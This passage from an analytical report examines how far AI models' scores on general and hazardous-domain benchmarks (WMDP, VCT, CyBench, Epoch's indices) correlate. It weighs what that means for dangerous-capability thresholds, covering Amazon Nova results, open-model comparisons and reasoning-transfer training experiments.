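*C_m* is the capability of model *m*, *D_b* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and it is again 50% when capability equals difficulty. On a benchmark with an invented slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 140, a model with a capability of 150 would score 73%, and one with a capability of 130 would score 27%.

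A program finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores at once. Not every model has to be tested on every benchmark. If some models were tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores determine the relative difficulty of the two, so models tested on only one of them can be compared. The fitted curve also predicts a model's score on any benchmark it hasn't been tested on.

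This formula gives each model only one capability value, so if a model is unusually good at biology, that strength shows up as an error in the forecast. Epoch AI reports that the errors are generally small and that the median rank correlation between the index and its component benchmarks is 0.90, with a range of 0.46 to 0.96. These figures make the index look somewhat better than it is, because each benchmark was used to compute the index. Epoch also publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics, which suggests that one number does not capture everything.

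### What a correlation of 0.73 leaves unexplained

A correlation of 0.73 sounds high, but it leaves a lot of room for error when an evaluator wants to predict one model's score. With standardised scores, the best straight-line prediction for the second benchmark is *r* times the score on the first. The typical size of the error, as a standard deviation, is

√(1 − r²)

For *r* = 0.73, the typical error in predicting a model's score on the second benchmark from its score on the first is √(1 − 0.533) = 0.68 standard deviations. Without the first score, the evaluator could only guess the average, and the typical error would be one standard deviation, so knowing the first score removes about a third of the error. If scores on the second benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical error is about 10 points, and a range that covers 95% of models extends about 20 points either side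 of the prediction.

The calculation treats Epoch's rank correlation as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If scores are normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.73 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75, which would lower the error only to 0.67. The table uses the same method for other correlations. Its last column gives the chance that a model one standard deviation above average on the first benchmark is below average on the second.

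| Correlation | Variance explained | Typical error (standard deviations) | Chance of falling below average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0.68 | 46% | 0.73 | 18% |
| 0.73 | 53% | 0.68 | 14% |
| 0.79 | 62% | 0.61 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 0.44 | 2% |
| 0.97 | 94% | 0.24 | under 0.1% |

Threshold decisions are harder than these chances suggest. Suppose a policy sets a capability threshold one standard deviation above the average in the second domain. At a correlation of 0.73, a model one standard deviation above average in the first domain has a 35% chance of crossing it. A model two standard deviations above average has a 75% chance, so one in four such models would get safeguards it didn't need if they were assigned from the first test alone. A model that is average in the first domain still has a 7% chance of crossing the threshold, and an evaluator who skipped the second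 test would miss a model that did.

Using many general benchmarks instead of one improves predictions, but some error remains. In the analysis by Haznitrama and colleagues, a typical benchmark has a loading of 0.87 on the general factor, so even an evaluator who knew that factor exactly would predict the benchmark's score with an error of √(1 − 0.75), or half a standard deviation. Adding general tests can't reduce the error below that. The evaluator would need a test of the domain itself, or of something more closely related to it than general capability.

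### Release date, size and the range of models

Newer models usually do better at almost everything, and this alone can produce a high correlation between two otherwise unrelated abilities. In a hypothetical sample, half the models are from an older generation and half are from a newer one. Within each generation, biology and cyber scores are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 10 points, but the newer generation averages 40 points higher on both. The correlation across the whole sample is 0.8. Yet for a new model whose release date is known, the biology score would not help predict cyber ability.

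Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on each of the five benchmarks. After the adjustment, all the correlations were still positive, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The average correlation, calculated from these shares, fell from about 0.87 to 0.71. Krakauer gives the starting value as 0.82, but that figure appears to come from a different set of eight benchmarks.

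Most of the agreement therefore remained after adjusting for date, though fitting a straight line may remove only part of the time trend. The sample also includes both small and large models, which developers often release at the same time. The large model tends to be better at everything, and adjusting for date doesn't remove that difference.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, focuses mainly on model size. It uses data on 4,395 openly available models and 19 groups of reasoning questions. The average rank correlation between groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted from each model's parameter count. With a correlation of 0.48, the typical error in predicting one score from another is 0.88 standard deviations, compared with 1 for guessing the average.

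Kearns argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a standard factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance and tracked the number of parameters moderately well. The thesis's preferred statistical model, which includes size explicitly, instead produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%, and a third with 14%. But that model also corrects for the curved relationship between ability and scores. A version with the correction but no information about size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the correction, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

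In the thesis, Kearns also predicted models' scores on each of 19 groups of questions, using either their scores on the other 18 groups or their size alone. Predictions from size alone had larger errors for all 19 groups. Size explains part of why benchmarks agree, but the other scores carry extra information, which counts against the stronger claim. Kearns's preferred model had a lower average error than a principal component method, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

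Correlations can also be misleadingly low when an analyst looks only at models of similar ability, because their scores differ less and chance and specialisation account for more of the differences. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.73 across all models, the correlation would be only about 0.47 among a group with half the usual spread on the first benchmark. The typical error in predicting the second score from the first would be the same number of points in both cases.

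Epoch AI warns about both effects. One benchmark it uses, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank in much the same order on almost any test. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, and some of those might rank differently on different benchmarks. An evaluator deciding about a new leading model usually compares it with others released within a few months, so the lower correlation is often the relevant one.

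The narrow-range problem also affects the "fall" in Krakauer's title. The first component explained 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer interprets the drop as growing specialisation. The general factor may have weakened, but it may also be unchanged and measured over a smaller range. The second period is half as long, and several benchmarks were approaching their maximum scores, which would shrink the differences between models. Seven models is also a very small sample.

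### Most subjects agree, a few don't

School and university subjects are closer to the threat domains than coding or puzzle benchmarks. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test that ranges from law to virology. Correlations between pairs of subjects ran from 0.489 to 0.991, with a median of 0.916. At the median, the typical error in predicting a model's score in one subject from its score in another is 0.40 of a standard deviation, much lower than Epoch's 0.68.

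The team then estimated each model's ability in each subject, and a general ability that is as close as possible, on average, to the 56 subject abilities. The table gives the rank correlation between general ability and ability in selected subjects.

| Subject | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---:|
| College biology | 0.997 |
| High school chemistry | 0.984 |
| Virology | 0.981 |
| Computer security | 0.981 |
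| College chemistry | 0.964 |
| College physics | 0.928 |
| Abstract algebra | 0.847 |
| Global facts | 0.697 |
| College mathematics | 0.442 |

Virology, chemistry and computer security all come close to the general ranking, which seems to support cross-domain prediction strongly. One reason for caution is that the method penalises differences between subjects, which makes the estimates more stable but also pulls subjects towards the general ranking. The median of 0.916 comes from the raw scores, so it doesn't have this problem.

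The sample is another reason. About 98% of the models are community variants of a small number of base models, and of those with a recorded size, half have around 7 billion parameters. Adapting a base model to write better dialogue leaves most of its knowledge of viruses and chemistry unchanged, so the 4,272 models provide far fewer than 4,272 independent tests of whether ability in the two subjects is correlated. Most of the models are also small and old by current standards.

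The hardest questions fit the pattern least. The method gave no weight to about a fifth of the questions, because success on them didn't increase with ability. Models answered only 17.1% of these correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the models that did better on them tended to have slightly lower general ability. Such questions were especially common in virology and college chemistry, among other subjects. Some may have wrong answer keys or misleading wording. But if some are sound questions about specialist facts, the high correlation for virology comes from the easier part of the subject, while the harder part matters most for a dangerous-capability evaluation.

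When Xie and colleagues forced all 56 subjects to share a single ranking, 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places, and their median position dropped from 234 to 1,399. These models did particularly well on questions that didn't fit the single ranking, many of them in moral scenarios, professional law and elementary mathematics. A rule that works for most models can therefore be badly wrong for those with an unusual profile.

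### Deep or contingent

These correlations don't explain why scores on different benchmarks rise together. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities that each need their own work, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them to meet customers' demand for models that can do many things.

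Some AI systems have had narrow abilities and others broad ones. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text from the web and then outdid specialised systems at many language tasks. In a similar debate about people, some psychologists treat general intelligence as a real capacity that causes good performance, while others think a general factor can arise simply because different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities.

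Epoch AI's evidence for the contingent world is its second principal component. Models that score high on it tend to be strong at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest are all OpenAI models, including GPT-5. Epoch AI connects this with Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Claude was not as exceptional at advanced mathematics, which it should have been if work on coding had raised a single underlying ability.

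The component is weak evidence on its own, because it is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis and Epoch had to fill in missing scores from the five most similar models. Epoch's analysis covers models only up to GPT-5, and developers' priorities may have changed since. Epoch suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence for the contingent world, but concedes that such training could improve performance on other tasks.

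After Krakauer subtracted the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, the 10 remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and 7 were negative. The subtraction makes a negative average almost automatic, because when five scores are measured against their common level, some must lie above it and others below. For five equally weighted benchmarks, the expected average is −0.25. The negative average is therefore weak evidence for separate abilities, or for Krakauer's conclusion that models trade one skill for another once general ability is removed. The two clearly positive correlations are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and coding correlated with grade-school arithmetic at 0.53, although both figures are uncertain because they come from only 19 models.

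Burnell and colleagues' data pose a clearer problem for a strict version of the deep world. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50). If only one ability existed, this training should not go with higher scores on one factor and lower scores on the other.

Epoch proposes a more direct test, which is to find a benchmark for something unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained for and check whether scores on it follow general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues' main experiment comes close to this. They adapted three psychological tests, which involve completing visual patterns, searching boxes for hidden tokens, and working out a card-sorting rule that changes without warning. Across 10 models, the average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average score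 on 11 standard benchmarks. We would expect this in the deep world, although with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.97.

Scores on the battery's visual patterns, by contrast, correlated at only 0.09 with the general average, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, across six models. The sample is again tiny, but taken at face value, a model's general capability barely predicts its score on these puzzles, while a closely related test predicts it well. Nobody outside the developers knows whether their training data included similar material, so neither result settles the question.

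The evidence best fits a mixture of shared ability and developers' priorities. Larger models trained on broad data improve at many things without separate work on each, which accounts for much of the general factor, and developers' priorities account for some of the rest. For the threat domains, how much each cause contributes matters more than the size of the correlation. A correlation between biology and cyber that comes mostly from shared ability should persist when developers change what they work on, but one that comes from developers improving both at once could disappear as soon as a developer focuses on hacking tools or removes pathogen data from training. The correlation among past models could be 0.73 in either case, so distinguishing them requires training experiments that change one ability and measure the other.

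## Correlations among benchmarks of hazardous knowledge and skill

To compare the threat domains directly, evaluators need scores from many models on tests of hazardous subjects. WMDP, the source of Beam's chemistry questions, is the most convenient of these tests because it covers biology, chemistry and cyber in one four-option multiple-choice format. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented it both as a measure of hazardous knowledge and as a tool for studying unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model.

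### What the benchmarks test

WMDP mostly tests factual knowledge. It has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. The chemistry questions range from general knowledge to procurement, synthesis and deployment. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the cyber questions cover the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to the steps after a break-in.

Several biology tests put more weight on troubleshooting. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), on which GPT-6 Astra outscored human virologists, excludes explicitly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, on which Beam came first, covers organisms that biosecurity experts chose for their possible use in weapons. ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench collection of biology tests, has 108 questions. In each one, the model must identify which correction would fix an error inserted into a laboratory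 procedure. BioLP-bench also uses altered procedures, but the model must find the mistake and describe it in its own words, and a second model grades the answer.

Chemistry has fewer tests. One, Chem-Vision, appears in Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*. It uses pictures of 105 chemical structures, some dangerous and some safe, to test whether a model answers correctly and whether it declines when it should. CyBench tests cyber skills with 40 challenges from hacking competitions.

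| Benchmark | Domain | Mainly tests | What stands in for the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biology, chemistry, cyber | Knowledge | Related facts that are safe to publish |
| VCT | Biology | Troubleshooting | Practical work with viruses |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Biology | Troubleshooting | Laboratory methods for pathogens of concern |
| ProtocolQA | Biology | Troubleshooting | Ordinary procedures with an error inserted |
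| BioLP-bench | Biology | Troubleshooting | Ordinary procedures, with open-ended answers |
| Chem-Vision | Chemistry | Knowledge, reasoning and refusal | Recognising and judging chemicals from pictures |
| CyBench | Cyber | Reasoning and practical skill | Competition puzzles on isolated machines |

### How closely WMDP follows general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) correlated scores on WMDP and other safety benchmarks with a general capability score for the models of that time. They suspected that many safety benchmarks simply reward more capable models. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

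They ran 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU, school mathematics and medical exam questions, on 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They used each model's score on the first principal component of the standardised results as its capabilities score. This component captured 71% of the variance among chat models and 78% among base models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and the score on each safety benchmark.

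Their second yardstick was the amount of computation used in training. Where no figure had been published, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. They had estimates for 21 of the chat models.

| Part of WMDP | Capability, chat models | Capability, base models | Training compute, chat models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
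| Biology | −0.875 | −0.925 | −0.911 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | −0.908 | −0.830 |
| Cyber | −0.860 | −0.884 | −0.857 |

The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues inverted WMDP accuracy, so a model that knows more about hazardous subjects gets a lower score. They did this so that a higher score would mean a safer model on every benchmark. Without the inversion, all nine correlations would be positive.

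These correlations are strong. Among chat models, scores on the WMDP biology questions correlated more strongly with the capabilities score than eight of the 12 benchmarks used to compute it did. Training compute alone predicted the models' ranking on biology about as well as the 12 benchmarks combined.

The sample ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to a Falcon model with 180 billion, so the relationships are probably weaker among today's leading models.

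In the same analysis, tests that relied less on knowledge correlated much more weakly with general capability. For a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.50 among chat models and 0.38 among base models. The share of direct harmful requests that a chat model resisted correlated only weakly with its capabilities score, at −0.09 for biological and chemical requests and −0.20 for cybercrime.

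### From general capability to a correlation between domains

Ren and colleagues did not report how WMDP's biology scores correlate with its chemistry scores, but their figures limit what that correlation could be. If two tests both follow a third measure closely, they can't be unrelated to each other. When biology correlates with general capability at *r*_b and chemistry at *r*_c, the correlation between biology and chemistry must lie in the range

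r_b × r_c ± √((1 − r_b²) × (1 − r_c²))

For chat models, the first term is 0.875 × 0.811 = 0.71, and the second is √(0.234 × 0.342) = 0.28. The correlation between biology and chemistry is therefore between 0.43 and 0.99. The formula works for rank correlations because they are ordinary correlations calculated on ranks.

The middle of the range is the correlation that would result if biology and chemistry had nothing in common beyond general capability. The table gives the lowest possible value and the middle value for each pair. The highest is at least 0.99 in every case.

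| Pair | Chat models, lowest | Chat models, middle | Base models, lowest | Base models, middle |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology and chemistry | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Biology and cyber | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Chemistry and cyber | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The true correlations probably lie above the middle, because the three parts of WMDP share a format, and a model that is good at eliminating wrong options will score higher on all of them. Still, with a correlation of 0.71, the typical error in predicting a chemistry score from a biology score is 0.70 standard deviations, about the same as for two of Epoch's general benchmarks.

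Task analysis suggested that biology and chemistry should be more closely related to each other than either is to cyber. The middle values don't show this pattern, but they couldn't, because they leave out everything biology and chemistry share apart from general capability. Detecting a special link between the two would require individual models' scores.

### Three Amazon models side by side

Amazon tested three models in its Nova family on the same biology and chemistry benchmarks. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier under the Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compared Nova Premier with the earlier Nova Pro, and a later assessment added Nova 2.0 Lite.

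| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| WMDP biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| VCT | 15% | 30% | 29% |

The WMDP biology score did not change from Nova Pro to Nova 2.0 Lite, while the chemistry score rose 8 points and scores on the three biology troubleshooting tests rose 13 to 15 points. An evaluator who had seen only the WMDP biology scores would have expected no gain in chemistry and missed most of the progress in biology.

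The models also rank differently in the two subjects, with Premier leading on WMDP biology and Lite on WMDP chemistry. The correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.14, though a correlation from three models means very little.

The differences between Premier and Lite could be partly due to chance. The sampling error is about 2 points for a chemistry score, which is based on 408 questions, and about 1 point for a biology score, which is based on 1,273. Krishna and colleagues also ran Lite at three levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result for each test, which raises its scores slightly. The 8-point gain in chemistry over Nova Pro is harder to explain in these ways.

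In cybersecurity too, greater knowledge did not always come with greater practical skill. Nova Premier answered more cybersecurity questions correctly than Nova Pro but solved no larger share of the 40 hacking challenges in CyBench. Premier's result may partly reflect safeguards rather than ability, because in one challenge content filters stopped it after it had outlined a working approach but before it produced the final code. Nova 2.0 Lite later solved more of the challenges than Nova Pro, with most of the gains on easy ones. Amazon reports a 7.5% improvement, which is three challenges out of 40 if it means percentage points.

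### Thirteen open models

Reflection AI's comparison for Beam covers 13 open-weight models from many developers, all much newer than those in *Safetywashing*. Scores on the WMDP chemistry questions ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. GLM-5.3 scored highest, followed by GLM-5.2 at 77.5% and Kimi K3 at 77%. Beam scored near the bottom.

Some of these models rank similarly in chemistry and biology. GLM-5.2 was second in chemistry, first on the text-only virology questions and second on the pathogen questions. Kimi K3 was third in chemistry and led two of the biology tests. Others rank differently in the two subjects. GLM-5.3 beat Beam by almost 16 points in chemistry but scored 37.5% to Beam's 37.9% on World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended questions about research findings.

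Beam's low rank in chemistry may be partly due to how Reflection AI ran the test. For the biology questions, each model could reason at its highest setting before answering. For the chemistry questions, Reflection AI followed WMDP's standard procedure and recorded only which of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability immediately after the question, so a model that relies on working through problems could not benefit from doing so. Because the biology test measured reasoning as well as recall and the chemistry test measured only recall, a difference in rank need not reflect a difference between the subjects.

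The biology tests also rank models differently. Beam came eighth on general molecular biology, eighth on World-Class Biology, joint third on virology and first on pathogens. Chance accounts for some of this. The five best models on the pathogen test were within one point of each other, and with 100 questions the sampling error of a single score is about 5 points. But an evaluator who wants to predict chemistry results from biology results still has to choose which biology test to use.

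### Knowledge and skill within cyber

Published cyber scores can show how well a knowledge test predicts practical skill in its own domain. If it predicts poorly, a knowledge test from another domain is unlikely to do better. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for 21 model set-ups on four tests of security knowledge and on CyBench. Three models appear twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

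To calculate the rank correlation, average each set-up's four knowledge scores, rank the averages from 1 to 21, and rank the CyBench scores in the same way, giving tied set-ups the average of their ranks. The middle rank is 11. For each set-up, multiply the distance of its knowledge rank from 11 by the distance of its CyBench rank from 11. These products add up to 661. The squared distances add up to 770 for knowledge and, because of the ties, 760 for CyBench. The correlation is

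661 / √(770 × 760) = 0.86

This is high, but the sample again ranges from small models to the leading ones of mid-2025. The prediction is much worse among set-ups with similar knowledge scores. Five that averaged between 83.3% and 84.1% on the knowledge tests each solved between 2 and 8 of the 40 challenges.

Reasoning explains part of that spread. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3-32b went from 2 solved challenges to 7, while its average on the knowledge tests rose by less than one percentage point. The smaller Qwen-3-8b went from none to 2, while its knowledge average fell from 79.9% to 78.3%. Each model's weights were the same in both settings, so reasoning had made the models better at using what they knew over many steps without adding to their knowledge.

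The same change could well improve laboratory troubleshooting. If so, a model's skill in one domain would predict its skill in the other better than a knowledge test from either domain would. No published table reports scores on both CyBench and a laboratory troubleshooting test for enough models to check this.

### Epoch's cyber index

Epoch AI's general capabilities index draws on almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch built a separate cyber index, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. The method starts from the same logistic formula as the general index. Epoch first adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and jointly fits every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope, which puts all the benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch then keeps the difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber scores alone.

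The gap between a model's cyber index and its general index measures its residual in cyber. In Epoch's example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 160. A 5-point gap in cyber means the same. On a cyber benchmark with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.1 (an invented value), a model with a cyber index of 160 and a general index of 155 would score 62%, compared with the 50% expected from its general index.

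The general index contains very little cyber material, so the comparison tests whether results mostly from outside the cyber domain can predict results within it. The correlations between the index and its own component benchmarks don't test this, because those benchmarks are part of the index.

Small gaps between the cyber and general indices should still be interpreted cautiously. Epoch estimates the uncertainty in each cyber value by resampling the model's cyber results and refitting its capability 2,000 times, and a gap well within that uncertainty may be noise. Epoch has also moved the general index to a newer statistical procedure than the cyber index uses, and the cyber index may lag behind updates to the general index. For some models, the gap can't be calculated. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a cyber index but too few general results for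 a general index.

Epoch AI warns that its domain indices can't show whether one domain is progressing faster than another, because it scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as its general index. It fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on each index. If models had improved twice as fast in cyber as in everything else between those two releases, the cyber index would still show a rise of 20 points. The index can show that one model made a sudden jump, or that a developer's models went from below expectations in cyber to above them. Comparing the pace of progress in cyber with that in other domains requires the raw scores.

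### Different rates of progress

The raw scores suggest that models have improved at different speeds in different domains. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers models from 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025, reports that the best score on WMDP's cyber questions rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, while scores on the chemistry questions rose only slightly and varied little between models. Both sets of questions come from the same benchmark and offer four options, so this comparison avoids the difference in format that complicates most others.

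It is less clear that models' knowledge of chemistry really improved more slowly. About a year later, the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison still scored only 78.2% on the chemistry questions. Scores could in theory rise further, but some questions may have disputed answers, which would put the practical maximum below 100%. Developers were also working hard on coding over the same period, which would help models with cyber questions but do little for chemistry questions.

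The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own sets of biology and chemistry questions. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models are far past the level of experts with doctorates on the biology questions, while chemistry is "fast catching up". The experts scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, so a model that scored 43% on both would have passed the expert level in biology but not in chemistry. Whether a model passes a threshold based on expert performance depends on the experts' scores in that domain as well as its own.

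AISI also compares models' cyber skills with levels of human experience. In 2023, models could complete tasks suited to someone with less than a year's experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years. Models have improved quickly in all three domains, but they did not reach expert level in all of them at the same time.

### Saturation, format and missing tests

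A benchmark is saturated when most models score so close to its practical maximum that it no longer distinguishes them. WMDP's biology questions are nearly saturated for Amazon's models, which all scored 82% to 84% even though their VCT scores ranged from 15% to 30%. Saturation of the biology test could therefore produce a weak correlation between biology and chemistry scores even if the underlying abilities still rise together.

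All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison scored at least 48.3% on the pathogen questions, above the expert reference of 31%. The test still ranks the models to some extent, but because they all beat the expert reference, doing so can't show which of them would cross a threshold in chemistry.

A test's format can matter as much as its subject. Nova Premier scored 48% on the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA. GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model, scored lower on OpenAI's 108-question troubleshooting test, which appears to be an open-ended version of the same question set. Two multiple-choice tests in different subjects may therefore correlate more closely than a multiple-choice test and an open-ended test in the same subject. That correlation would partly reflect skill at answering multiple-choice questions.

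Chemistry tests are scarce, which makes this hard to determine. Most published comparisons rely on WMDP's 408 chemistry questions, which test knowledge but not laboratory troubleshooting. Amazon's assessment of its Nova models includes one other chemistry test, Chem-Vision, which also rewards appropriate refusals. Lite leads on WMDP chemistry but falls between Pro and Premier on Chem-Vision. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), one leading developer's evaluations prioritize biology and include no internal or external test of chemical risk.

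There are almost no benchmark scores to correlate for radiological and nuclear weapons. WMDP has no section on either, though a few questions may touch on nuclear material, since Krishna and colleagues list radiochemical separations among the topics of WMDP's biology and chemistry questions. Amazon's release policy covers all four CBRN classes, but every automated CBRN benchmark in its two Nova assessments is about biology or chemistry. Kumar and colleagues wrote prompts covering all four classes, but these measure refusals. No published scores show whether models that do well in biology or chemistry also know more about nuclear weapons.

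## Training experiments on whether reasoning carries over between subjects

Researchers usually test whether abilities rise together because they share a cause by training a model to reason in mathematics or code, where a program can check the answers. They then compare the model's scores in subjects such as chemistry and medicine before and after the training. If those scores rise even though the training included no new chemistry or medicine, the subjects may share something that training can strengthen, as in Epoch's "deep" world.

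Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model.

These studies usually test science with GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Most use its Diamond subset, which has only 198 questions, so a single score has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points.

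### Two findings from 2024

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its steps before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) compared this with answering immediately, using 14 models and 20 datasets. Chain-of-thought prompting helped a great deal in mathematics and symbolic logic but much less elsewhere. On MMLU, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

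*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced two models' answers. The models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question. Within each of three simple mathematical tasks, the same documents tended to influence the answers to many questions, and these documents often showed how to reach a solution with a formula or code.

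Both findings suggest that reasoning should carry over between subjects that share a procedure, but not where the answer depends on a particular fact. Ruis and colleagues traced the influence of training data without changing it. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that did change the data, training models first on abstract, structured data with no real-world content and then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The first stage improved later learning in several of these areas.

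### Mathematics training and science scores

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, report some of the broadest transfer between subjects. They examined more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other areas. Gains carried over more often in models trained by reinforcement learning than in fine-tuned ones.

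The models differed in many other ways, so the team then trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems with each method. Reinforcement learning raised its GPQA score from 42.6% to 57.7%, and fine-tuning raised it to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning also raised its coding score from 29.7% to 40.6%, but fine-tuning lowered it to 21.9%.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained the same base model on 48,000 problems from the same collection. They also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that could already follow instructions. The table shows scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

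| Test | Qwen3, Huan and colleagues | Qwen3, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| School competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Healthcare exams (HEAD-QA) | 37.6 → 40.2 | 36.1 → 37.0 | 39.2 → 38.7 |
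| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |

The two studies used the same base model and the same source of problems, but GPQA scores rose by 15 points in one and 5 in the other. The later training run also improved hard mathematics by less than half as much, which probably explains part of the difference. Test settings also affect scores. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each GPQA question under slightly different settings, Qwen3's average rose from 36.7% to 46.0%.

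Gemma's apparent loss on GPQA nearly disappeared in that larger sample, where its score fell only from 39.0% to 38.6%. Mathematics training hardly improved Gemma's science, but it had hardly improved its mathematics either. Healthcare scores barely moved for either model. In the later study, this was partly because the test recorded the answer the model rated most likely without letting it reason first.

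In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one of six areas at a time. Mathematics, code and science scores rose even when the training problems came from another area. Scores on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and questions about tables improved little without training on the same kind of task. The researchers suggest that the models had seen plenty of mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so any reasoning practice helped them use that knowledge.

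### Gains from learning the answer format

A base model may produce the right answer but not put it where the grading program checks for it. Training in any subject can fix this, and the improvement then looks like transfer. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems in a single area. Mathematics training raised its score on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, from 10.7% to 19.6%, and science training raised it from 9.6% to 36.9%. Guessing among the four options earns 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer before training. The version trained on mathematics still did worse than guessing, so its 9-point gain is weak evidence that it got better at science.

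The planning test in the table has the same problem. The untrained Qwen3 model scored 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in the other, so most of the 55-point gain that Huan and colleagues measured probably came from how they collected answers. That gain accounts for most of their Transferability Index, which divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. They report an index of 79.6% for the four reasoning tests outside mathematics, but their published scores give about 15% when the planning test is excluded.

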